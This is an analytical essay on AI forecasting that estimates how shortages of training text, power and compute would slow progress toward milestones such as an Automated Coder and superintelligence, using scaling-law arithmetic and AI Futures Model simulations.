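In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge body of text, which developers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much text is available. It estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, based on the size of Google's index and the amount of text on an average page. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open datasets draw on, holds about 130 trillion. Adding private text, such as messages and closed social media, brings the total to about 3,100 trillion.

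Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They also thought that training on the same text several times could increase the effective stock up to fivefold. With both adjustments, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens. The largest datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, developers would use the whole stock in a single training run between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

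In its 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI reached a similar date with a shorter calculation. The indexed web held about 30 times as much text as the largest known dataset. Developers usually enlarge a model and its dataset together, so 30 times the text supports a model 30 times as large and a run with 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. At fourfold growth a year, compute would reach that level in about five years. Both estimates are below the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch expected power supplies to allow in 2030, so developers training only on text would run short of it up to a year before the trend reached that size. Epoch still ranked power as the tighter limit because it also counted images and video as training data.

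Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts dataset growth slightly higher, at 2.7-fold a year. It accepts that human text might run out by 2030 but argues that data as a whole will not. Projecting from a more recent model gives an earlier date for text. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 4 Scout, released in spring 2025, on 40 trillion tokens. If datasets grew 2.4- to 2.7-fold a year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027. This probably overstates what the largest models need, because Scout is a fairly small model for so much text.

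### Models that use more text

The 2028 estimate assumes that developers train in the compute-optimal way, choosing the model size and amount of text that give the best model for a fixed amount of compute. This means using about 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Many developers instead train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to serve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with five times as many tokens per parameter, text would run out about a year sooner, in a training run of only 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

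But progress would not slow that much sooner. A developer in this position could train a model five times larger on the same text before reaching the compute-optimal ratio. If its compute grew fourfold a year, this would take 14 months. Until then, extra compute would improve the model at least as much as before, though the larger models would cost more to run.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that the design of current models is a bigger problem. Many leading models are sparse, using only some of their parameters for each token. Sparse models make better use of compute, but they need more text. Nesov cites a January 2025 paper which found that a compute-optimal model needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model if it uses one parameter in eight, and about six times as many if it uses one in 32. Meta had found that 40 tokens per parameter was best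 for its largest Llama 3 model, so Nesov estimates that a model using one parameter in 32 would need 240 per active parameter.

The text a run needs is then

D = √(240 × C / 6)

where C is its compute. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which Nesov expected in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens, more than the whole effective stock. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion. He suggests that developers might manage this with 100 trillion tokens used 14 times, though probably not well.

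Developers who train on 240 tokens per parameter instead of 20 exhaust any given stock of data with a twelfth of the compute, or about 1.8 years sooner if compute grows fourfold a year. If Nesov is right, text is already scarce for the largest sparse models. But developers don't have to follow the compute-optimal ratio. They could use less sparse designs that need more compute, so the shortage would first reduce the advantage of sparsity.

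### What compute is worth on a fixed dataset

To estimate the slowdown, a forecaster needs a formula for how model size and data each affect performance. The usual one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model named Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The published exponents are 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with fixed compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

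At the compute-optimal point, shifting a little compute from parameters to data or back makes no difference to the loss. This requires

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The data term therefore makes up α/(α + β), or 55%, of the loss above E, and the parameter term the other 45%. If a developer keeps increasing parameters and data in the best proportion, the loss above E falls as C^(−αβ/(α + β)), or C^(−0.154).

Now suppose that the supply of text stops growing at this point. A developer with k times as much compute can only make the model k times larger. The parameter term shrinks by k^α while the data term stays where it is. Let m be the increase in compute that would have given the same improvement with enough data. Then

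m^(−αβ/(α + β)) = (βk^(−α) + α) / (α + β)

With ten times as much compute, the parameter term falls to 46% of its old value, so the loss above E falls to 0.45 × 0.46 + 0.55 = 0.755 of its old value. A developer with enough text would have needed only 6.2 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The average slowdown factor over this stretch is therefore ln 6.2 / ln 10, or 0.80.

| Increase in compute | Equivalent increase with enough data | Average factor so far | Factor at that point | Time taken at 4.2-fold a year |
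|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 1 | 0 |
| 10-fold | 6.2-fold | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.6 years |
| 100-fold | 18-fold | 0.63 | 0.33 | 3.2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 31-fold | 0.50 | 0.16 | 4.8 years |
| Unlimited | 50-fold | – | 0 | – |

The fourth column is the slope, (α + β)k^(−α) / (βk^(−α) + α). It starts at one because extra parameters and extra data are equally valuable at the compute-optimal point, so a data freeze slows progress gradually. A power freeze, by contrast, cuts the growth of training compute to about a quarter of its old rate almost at once. But under a data freeze, even unlimited compute would be worth no more than a 50-fold increase in compute with enough data, which is less than three years of growth at the recent pace.

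The published exponents contain an error, but it hardly affects these results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original researchers had rounded the exponents, and their fitting program had stopped too early. Refitting the formula gave exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. With those values, 10, 100 and 1,000 times more compute are worth 6.4, 19 and 34 times more, and the ceiling is 56 times.

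Extrapolating the formula is riskier. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and tested it on larger ones, and its predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. The figures for a 1,000-fold increase are therefore much less reliable than those for a tenfold one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula, which had smaller errors in most of the paper's extrapolation tests.

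The calculation also covers only pretraining loss and leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards, including reinforcement learning. But it expresses the lost improvement as lost compute, so a forecaster can put the result into a model that links compute to time horizons without knowing how loss translates into horizons.

Algorithmic progress could soften the slowdown or make it worse. Experiments don't need a growing stock of text, so researchers would keep finding better methods. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, the overall factor after a 100-fold increase in compute would be

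s = (0.33 × ln 4 + ln 3) / (ln 4 + ln 3) = 0.62

This assumes that new methods remain as valuable as before. A method that only makes computation more efficient allows a larger model, but increasing model size helps less and less when the dataset is fixed. If all algorithmic progress were of this kind, the factor at the same date would be only about 0.1. A method that lets a model learn more from each token reduces the data term, and is more valuable in a shortage. Villalobos and colleagues say that part of past algorithmic progress came from using data better, but they don't know how much.

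### Using the same text again

The table assumes that a model reads each text once. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to see what happens when a model reads the same text many times. Repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to four epochs, or passes through the dataset. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once.

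After that, repetition becomes less useful. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates the value of repeated text with the formula D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)), where U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. The constant R*, which sets how slowly repeated text loses value, is estimated at about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 epochs are worth about 10.5 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times. Parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text lose value faster than repeated text does.

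A version of the earlier calculation can include both effects. Suppose a developer has just used all its text once at the compute-optimal point, and from then on divides extra compute between a larger model and more epochs. Setting R* to 15 for parameters as well, which is slightly generous, gives these results:

| Increase in compute | Average factor, text read once | Average factor, text repeated |
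|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 100-fold | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Repetition also raises the ceiling from 50-fold to about 250-fold. By these figures, a shortage of text would hardly slow progress over the first hundredfold increase in compute.

A forecaster should not count the benefit of repeating text twice. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, and the unique text of usable quality is closer to 100 trillion. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, developers would run out of unique text about 15 months before they exhausted the effective stock, or around 2027 rather than 2028. The milder factors apply to the earlier date. By the later date, developers would already have used the most valuable repetitions, so the factors for text read once would be closer to the truth.

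The results may also not hold for much larger datasets. A commenter on Nesov's post points out that a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens already contains the same facts explained in many ways, so models might gain less from training on it again. The experiments used less than a trillion tokens and did not test this. Nesov answers that the alternative to repeating data is often training on worse text. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' tests, training twice on the better half of a dataset worked better than training once on the whole dataset.

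### Methods for training when data is scarce

For most of the history of language models, text was plentiful, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that need less of it. Some have now started. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard methods, models that were too large or trained on the same text too many times began to memorise it, and their loss rose. This contradicts the formulas above, in which extra parameters and epochs never do harm.

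Kim and colleagues prevented this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that penalises large parameter values. The best value for their largest models was 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two techniques combined. Running eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one, but the researchers could train a single small model to imitate all eight and keep 83% of the benefit of averaging.

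A forecaster can convert such gains into time. Model size and data grow roughly in step, because α and β are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows in its derivation of the compute-optimal ratio. A method that makes text go x times further therefore supports x² times as much compute and postpones the shortage by

2 × ln x / ln(annual growth in compute) years

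At fourfold growth, a 5.17-fold gain is worth 2.4 years. Kim and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that the gain persists with more data, but their dataset was over a million times smaller than the effective stock of text. Their results also suggest that the benefit of larger models runs out sooner than the Chinchilla formula implies. On a fixed dataset, a model ten times larger closed about 90% of the gap to the best achievable loss, compared with the 54% the formula predicts. Most of the gain from extra compute would then come early.

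In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found further gains by changing how models train on repeated text. A model normally adjusts its parameters after each large batch of text. With smaller batches, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for 20 epochs instead of 8. Rearranging the documents before each epoch and changing how the model stores its vocabulary extended this to 32 epochs. The loss fell from 3.124 to 2.946.

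But training with small batches is slow because the model must process them one after another. Min's extrapolation suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters could need more than 20 years to get nearly all the benefit from 10 trillion tokens. Developers gain little from runs longer than about nine months, so they could not use most of these extra epochs, however many chips they had. They could still use some of the other changes, since changing the document order and vocabulary gave about half of the total improvement with conventional large batches, lowering the loss to 3.030.

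### Other sources of data

Developers could also look for data outside public text, but the supply of human text is close to fixed. Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and social media posts could delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and no single company holds them all.

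Images and video are more plentiful. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that they could triple the available data, enough for training runs about ten times larger, equivalent to about 1.6 years of growth. After adding audio and allowing for uncertainty, it put the total at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many text tokens an image is worth. Epoch also found little research on whether learning from images improves a model's use of language. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not be enough to prevent a shortage.

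Models can also write their own training data. Epoch's 2024 study speculatively estimates how much compute this would take. If a model uses ten times as much compute per answer to reason step by step, its answers are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times as much compute. A developer could train the next model on these answers, and producing them would take about as much compute as the training itself. The total compute needed would double, which takes six months when compute grows fourfold a year. After that, compute would be as useful as before and the slowdown factor would return to one.

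Generating synthetic data could take much more compute. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to generate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as to train it. An overhead of that size would use up more than three years of growth in a developer's compute. The quality of synthetic text could also be a problem. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces this loss. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and researchers have less evidence that it works elsewhere.

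Reinforcement learning takes this further, because the model produces its own attempts and people supply only tasks and a way to check the answers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects this to let compute keep growing even if data from people grows much more slowly. Nesov was more doubtful in 2025, citing two studies. In one, researchers matched the results of reinforcement learning by showing a model just 1,000 worked examples. In the other, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. If so, a shortage of text for pretraining would eventually limit reinforcement learning too.

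Progress since then makes a strict limit of this kind less likely. The longest time horizons have reached about a working week, probably in large part through reinforcement learning. But developers improved their pretrained models over the same period, so this progress doesn't show how far reinforcement learning could go without new text. It is also weak evidence about tasks whose answers are hard to check.

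### If power runs short too

A power shortage would make a data shortage less severe, because developers with less compute need less text. If frozen power held compute growth to 1.4-fold a year, the text needed would grow only about 1.2-fold a year. If power and data stopped growing at the same time, the data factor from the Chinchilla formula would be 0.82 after three years, compared with 0.35 if compute had kept growing 4.2-fold a year. A forecaster can multiply the power and data factors, since one describes how fast compute grows and the other how much the extra compute helps, but has to calculate the data factor from the slower compute growth.

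### How forecasters allow for data

Most forecasters don't calculate a separate factor for data. Epoch AI treats the problem as surmountable and extends its trends to 2030. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that scaling would stall for lack of data, according to Villalobos and colleagues. The AI Futures Model has no separate input for data and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

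Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, corrects for this by judgement. In late 2025, the model with his inputs gave a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's whole coding staff. He set his own median later, at mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and data might become a bottleneck. He guessed that modelling data would lengthen his forecast "a bit", at least if developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data. The whole adjustment lengthens the wait from about five years to six and a half, which is equivalent to multiplying the average pace of progress by roughly 0.75. Data accounts for only part of that adjustment, so its own factor must be closer to one.

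The Chinchilla calculation gives a rough check on Lifland's judgement. Suppose data stops growing in mid-2028, nothing replaces it, and the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive in late 2030. If progress depended only on training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, it would arrive about two and a half years late. If algorithms also improved threefold a year and those gains kept their full value, the delay would be about seven months. His estimate of an 18-month delay from all causes falls between these figures, and substitutes for human text would shorten both calculated delays. A small adjustment for data is therefore reasonable, unless synthetic data and reinforcement learning work much worse than they have so far.

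## Why the date on which a limit binds changes the factor

A power or data limit slows only the progress that remains when it starts to bind, so the same shortage can delay a distant milestone by years and leave a nearer one untouched. Suppose a milestone is D years away on the baseline trajectory and a limit with a slowdown factor of s binds b years from now. Developers make b years of progress at full speed and the remaining D − b years at the lower speed, so the milestone arrives after

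b + (D − b)/s years

If b is later than D, the milestone arrives after D years, before the limit binds. Dividing D by the arrival time gives the average factor over the whole wait. The table uses a milestone four years away and a limit that cuts progress to a quarter of its speed.

| Limit binds | Milestone arrives after | Delay | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 16 years | 12 years | 0.25 |
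| After 1 year | 13 years | 9 years | 0.31 |
| After 3 years | 7 years | 3 years | 0.57 |
| After 5 years | 4 years | None | 1 |

Each year the limit is delayed brings the milestone three years closer, so a one-year error in the binding date shifts the forecast arrival by three years. An error in s matters most when the limit binds early. Halving the speed instead of quartering it brings the milestone six years closer if the limit binds after one year, but only two years closer if it binds after three.

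The same arithmetic applies to time horizons. Leading models could reportedly do tasks of about a working week in November 2026. If horizons keep doubling every four months, models will reach year-long tasks (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028 at 50% reliability and in July 2029 at 80%. A power limit that halved the speed of progress from January 2029, near the early end of the range of forecasts, would not affect the 50% milestone. It would delay the 80% milestone by about six and a half months, making the average factor from November 2026 to that milestone 0.83.

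The formula measures the remaining work in years of baseline progress. It therefore also holds when the baseline is accelerating, as long as s compares the two speeds at the same level of capability.

This calculation assumes that the limit lasts until the milestone arrives. A power shortage might end sooner, because developers can build new plants within a few years. A limit that lasts m years and ends before the milestone delays it by m(1 − s) years. In the table's example, a limit that began after one year and lasted two would delay the milestone by a year and a half. The milestone would arrive after 5.5 years instead of 13, and the average factor would be 0.73 instead of 0.31.

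A limit on the world's supply of computing may also slow the leading developers later than other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Suppose the leading developers hold 40%, growth in the world's total falls to 1.4-fold a year, and they can outbid other users until they hold 80%. Their compute could then keep growing 3-fold a year for another 11 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, so its growth would drop abruptly from 3-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

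### The AI Futures Model

In the formula, s is constant, but in a simulation the effect of a limit can change over time. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a new version of its AI Futures Model at the end of 2025. Users can change how fast compute grows in each year and see when the milestones arrive.

The model is built around a feedback loop. A developer's experiment compute, staff and AI systems produce research effort, which improves algorithms with diminishing returns. Better algorithms and more training compute produce more capable AI systems, which add to research effort. The model links the time horizon to effective compute rather than to the date, so slower growth in compute slows the growth of horizons.

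Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, which can replace a project's whole coding staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the developers guess what time horizon such a system would need and then estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate the required compute, one based on how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies and the other on revenue.

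The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can fully automate AI research because it chooses and interprets experiments as well as the best human researcher. The model's last milestone is superintelligence, a system whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

The AI Futures Model's developers acknowledge that only some of its parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of these guesses can change the forecast more than any assumption about power. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, against 8 in its own. It finds that changing one of the 33, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028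 to 2049. A limit that binds in 2029 would not affect the 2028 forecast, but under the 2049 forecast it would slow almost all of the remaining progress for as long as it lasted.

### Stopping compute growth in 2027 or 2029

In 2026, one of the model's developers used it to estimate what would happen if compute for both training and experiments stopped growing. The estimate appeared in an informal comment in a forum discussion of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a moratorium on new AI data centres, and it used the parameter values of Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer. In the simulations where compute growth continued uninterrupted, the Automated Coder arrived in early 2030 and superintelligence followed 1.33 years later.

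| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Factor from the stop to the Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence | Factor for this later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Early 2030 | 1 | 1.33 years | 1 |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 0.55 | 4 years | 0.33 |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | About 0.25 | Well over 5 years | Below 0.27 |

If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, progress towards the Automated Coder slows by a factor of about four, which matches another commenter's guess. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, progress from then on slows by less than a factor of two.

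The factor for the 2029 case also depends on when the forecaster starts counting. From the start of 2029, the Automated Coder takes 2.2 years to arrive instead of 1.2, a factor of 0.55. From the start of 2027, it takes 4.2 years instead of 3.2, a factor of 0.76. Both factors describe the same simulation, so a forecaster who quotes either should give the starting date with it.

The simple formula explains most of the difference between the two simulations. Stopping compute growth in 2027 delays the Automated Coder by about nine years. If the same factor of about 0.25 applied from the start of 2029, the Automated Coder would arrive in the second half of 2033, a delay of about three and a half years. The delay is shorter because less of the work remains. The 2029 simulation gives a delay of only one year because the slowdown takes time to build up.

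That build-up also helps explain why the later step to superintelligence slows by more, since all of it happens after compute has stopped growing. AI systems can also do all the coding by then, so a shortage of experiments holds research back more than a shortage of labour. The developer thinks the threefold slowdown in the 2029 case is probably at least a slight underestimate, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing better hardware. That help would speed up the baseline but be less useful if compute could not grow.

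The result for superintelligence is less certain than for the Automated Coder. With Eli Lifland's parameter values, 38% of the simulations for the December 2025 version had a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating without more compute, purely because AI systems became better at choosing and interpreting experiments. In some other simulations, progress fizzled out and reached superintelligence only with further increases in compute. In those cases, a permanent stop to compute growth could postpone superintelligence indefinitely.

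These were quick calculations on an unreleased version of the model, and other people in the discussion expected a smaller effect. One commenter guessed that ending all computer chip production would make the wait for overwhelmingly superhuman AI 1.3 to 3 times as long, a factor of 0.33 to 0.77. He thought existing chips were probably enough to build it.

### Why software progress slows gradually

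When a developer's compute stops growing, training compute immediately stops adding to progress, but software progress slows gradually, as the experiments the developer couldn't run add up. If its compute would otherwise have tripled each year, the developer has a third of the experiment compute it would have had after one year, and a ninth after two.

The developer who ran the simulations also reconstructed the result by hand. Experiment compute currently grows about threefold a year and human labour about twofold. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2030, the team expects these rates to have fallen to about twofold and 1.5-fold. With the surveyed elasticities, compute growth then multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 each year, and labour growth multiplies it by 1.1 to 1.2. Using 1.4 and 1.15 as typical values, the share of growth in research effort that comes from experiment compute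 is

ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) = 0.71

or about 70%. After compute stops growing, research effort grows at about 30% of its old rate, and software progress eventually slows to 30% of its old speed as well.

The research equation behind the proportional model shows how long this takes. Let q be the share of growth in research effort that continues, and r the old growth rate of its logarithm. If software was progressing at its settled rate before the limit, its speed t years later, as a fraction of the old speed, is

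q / (1 − (1 − q)e^(−qrt))

Here q is 0.3 and r is ln(1.4 × 1.15), or 0.48. The table's last column assumes that training compute and algorithms contributed equally to progress before the limit.

| Years since compute stopped growing | Speed of software progress | Average software speed so far | Average factor for all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
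| 5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Over 12 years, software progress averages about half its old speed and training compute adds nothing, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of its old speed. The developer reached the same conclusion from a curve that Claude had drawn and warned might be wrong. The equation supports that reading.

The hand calculation works less well for the 2029 case. It implies that the last 1.2 years of baseline progress would take 3.5 years after compute stopped growing, but in the simulation they take 2.2 years. The calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which should be much larger by 2029. The developer expected this and other omissions to roughly cancel out in the 2027 case, but they may not in a later one. Algorithms may also account for more than half of progress by then, since the developers report that most progress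 in most of their simulations comes from software.

A freeze in power would be milder than either simulation, because developers could still replace old chips with more efficient ones. If compute kept growing 1.4-fold a year after the start of 2027 instead of stopping, the same hand calculation gives an arrival date for the Automated Coder between mid-2032 and late 2033, depending on whether compute would otherwise have grown 2.3-fold or threefold a year. The average factor would be roughly 0.5 to 0.6, about twice as high as when compute stops growing.

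### Slowdowns already in the baseline

The model's baseline already includes some scarcity. Its developers cite limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as reasons compute and labour may soon grow more slowly. Their December 2025 revision lowered the projected growth of both, which pushed back the projected date for full automation of coding by about a year. Forecasters who add a delay for a power shortage to the model's date could therefore count part of that shortage twice.

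Invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose that a milestone would take three years if compute kept growing at today's rate, but that ordinary limits on investment and construction will slow progress after the first year and stretch the wait to four. A power shortage, which also starts after one year, would cut progress to 0.3 of today's speed. The correct wait is

1 + (3 − 1)/0.3 = 7.7 years

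A forecaster who applied 0.3 to the four-year baseline would get 1 + (4 − 1)/0.3 = 11 years. This is 3.3 years too long because it counts the ordinary slowdown twice, once in the baseline and once in the factor. The four-year baseline needs a factor measured against the already slowed pace. Ordinary limits reduce that pace to two thirds of today's, so the right factor is 0.3 / 0.67 = 0.45, which again gives 7.7 years.

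The same correction applies to compute growth. Growth of 1.4-fold a year is 0.31 times as fast as threefold growth, but 0.49 times as fast as the twofold growth that the model's developers expect by 2030. The baseline should also include the longer lead times and cautious investment described in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

Some changes to a model delay its forecast without including the effect of a power limit. The December 2025 revision also moved the automation of coding another year later because the team began counting experiment compute as an input to software progress. This made the forecast more sensitive to the supply of compute but didn't assume a smaller supply.

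### Forecasts that have moved closer

The 2027 and 2029 simulations start from a forecast that the team has since abandoned. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project published another update on 10 November, after METR assessed the acceleration at Anthropic. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that all the forecasters on the team now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's earlier median was about 2030. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

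Some people who take these forecasts seriously don't accept the new dates. For example, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

If the team is right, a limit that binds in 2029 would come after both the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, so it would delay neither and its factor for each would be one. Even a complete stop in compute growth at the start of 2027 would have little time to affect a milestone due at the end of that year. The hand calculation gives a delay of about 21 months if training compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, and less than 10 months if algorithms contribute 70%. The corresponding delay in the original simulation was nine years.

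A forecaster with a slower baseline would expect the same shortage to have a much larger effect. In December 2025, Kokotajlo tried replacing the model's accelerating trend in time horizons with a steady exponential one, which delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. A limit starting at the beginning of 2029 would then affect at least five years of baseline progress, compared with 1.2 years in the forum calculation.

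### Averaging over uncertain dates

Forecasters rarely know when a limit will bind, or whether it will bind at all. Suppose that a milestone is four years away and that there is a 30% chance of a limit after one year, with a factor of 0.25. Otherwise no limit ever binds. The milestone arrives after 13 years if the limit binds and after 4 years if it doesn't. There are three ways to summarise this forecast:

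| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the average factors | 0.3 × 0.31 + 0.7 × 1 | 0.79 |
| Factor implied by the mean arrival | 4 / (0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 4) = 4 / 6.7 | 0.60 |
| Factor implied by the median arrival | 4 / 4 | 1 |

The mean factor does not give the mean arrival time because arrival time depends on the reciprocal of speed. A very slow scenario adds many years to the mean arrival time but can lower the mean factor only a little, since a factor cannot fall below zero. Calculating an arrival time from the mean factor of 0.79 gives 5.1 years, which is well short of the mean of 6.7 years and is not the arrival time in either scenario.

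The median does not move in this example, because the milestone still has a 70% chance of arriving on time. With other probabilities, the median can jump. If the limit binds after one year with a probability of 10%, after two years with 20%, and after three years with 25%, the chance of arriving on time is only 45%, and the median arrival is seven years. If the chance of a limit after three years were 15% instead, the chance of arriving on time would be 55% and the median would be back at four years. A forecaster who reports only a median can therefore hide a serious risk of a shortage, or make a small change in its probability look like a delay of several years.

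Uncertainty about the baseline needs the same treatment. Suppose the milestone is equally likely to be two or six years away without the limit, and a limit with a factor of 0.25 binds after three years. The milestone then arrives after 2 years in the fast case and 15 in the slow one, an average of 8.5. Putting the average baseline of four years into the formula gives only seven years, because it leaves out the slow case, where the limit adds nine years. The forecaster should calculate an arrival date for each combination of baseline and binding date, and only then take the average.

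The two dates may also depend on each other. Faster progress could increase revenue and demand for power, so the limit might bind sooner in the scenarios where the milestone is closest. Drawing the dates independently would then understate the limit's importance in those scenarios.

If the binding date and the factor are fixed, forecasters can apply the formula to each percentile of a forecast separately, because a later baseline date always gives a later arrival. In December 2025, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. A limit that halved the speed from the start of 2029 would move the 50% date to the start of 2036 and leave the 10% date at mid-2027. It would not change the chance that the Automated Coder arrives before 2029.

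## What happens if available compute is cut

A moratorium on new data centres stops a developer's compute from growing but lets it keep using the chips it already has. Power rationing, or a legal limit set below what developers already use, would take away some of their existing compute. Developers would immediately have to cut back both training and experiments, so progress would slow sooner and by more than under a moratorium.

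The most detailed estimate comes from an informal 2026 forum analysis by one of the AI Futures Model's developers. In that analysis, AI progress becomes about 6 times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8) when an AI company loses 90% of its R&D compute, including the compute that runs AI research agents.

The effect of a cut is measured against a developer whose compute stops growing at the same moment but stays at its old level. A forecaster whose baseline has growing compute must therefore also multiply by the effect of stopping growth. In the AI Futures simulation of a stop at the start of 2029, that factor was 0.55 up to the Automated Coder and 0.33 from there to superintelligence. For a tenfold cut on the same date, dividing the first factor by 5 and the second by 6 gives 0.11 and 0.06, and the two stages would take about 11 and 24 years. These figures are rough because they combine results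 from two versions of the model.

### Why the usual formula fails

The AI Futures Model and several similar simulations normally calculate effective compute as E = C × S, where C is all the training compute a developer has used so far and S is the current efficiency of its algorithms. This works tolerably while compute grows smoothly, but a sudden cut reduces the rate at which the developer uses compute, and the formula doesn't include that rate.

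Suppose a developer has used 10 units of training compute and was using 10 more each year. Rationing cuts this to 1 unit a year, just as the developer's algorithms become twice as efficient. If a forecaster applies the tenfold cut to C, effective compute immediately falls by nine tenths, as if the developer had deleted its best model. This exaggerates the slowdown. If the forecaster instead adds the year's 1 unit to C, effective compute rises from 10 to (10 + 1) × 2 = 22 within a year. This understates the slowdown, because the formula applies the new algorithms to compute that the developer used before it had them.

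The forum analysis instead treats training as one continuous run:

dE/dt = T × S

Better algorithms now raise the value of new compute only, so effective compute, E, rises from 10 to 12 in the example. The speed of progress, g, is the growth rate of E. It equals T × S / E, where T is the training compute spent per year and S is the efficiency of the algorithms. If T falls tenfold, so does g.

After that, progress partly recovers, following the equation

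dg/dt = g(h − g)

where h is the growth rate of T × S. Once T is constant, h is simply the growth rate of the algorithms. As the algorithms improve, each year's training adds more to the existing stock, and g rises until it equals h. For example, suppose algorithms had been improving tenfold a year and that progress had settled at that pace. After the cut, they improve at a steady 40% of their old exponential rate. Overall progress drops to 10% of its old speed, recovers to 18% after one year and 27% after two, and eventually approaches 40%. The first tenfold gain in effective compute takes 3.9 years instead of one.

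### The formula for the slowdown

To find the pace at which progress settles, the analysis adds the same kind of research equation as the proportional model, with φ in place of β:

growth rate of S = R / S^φ

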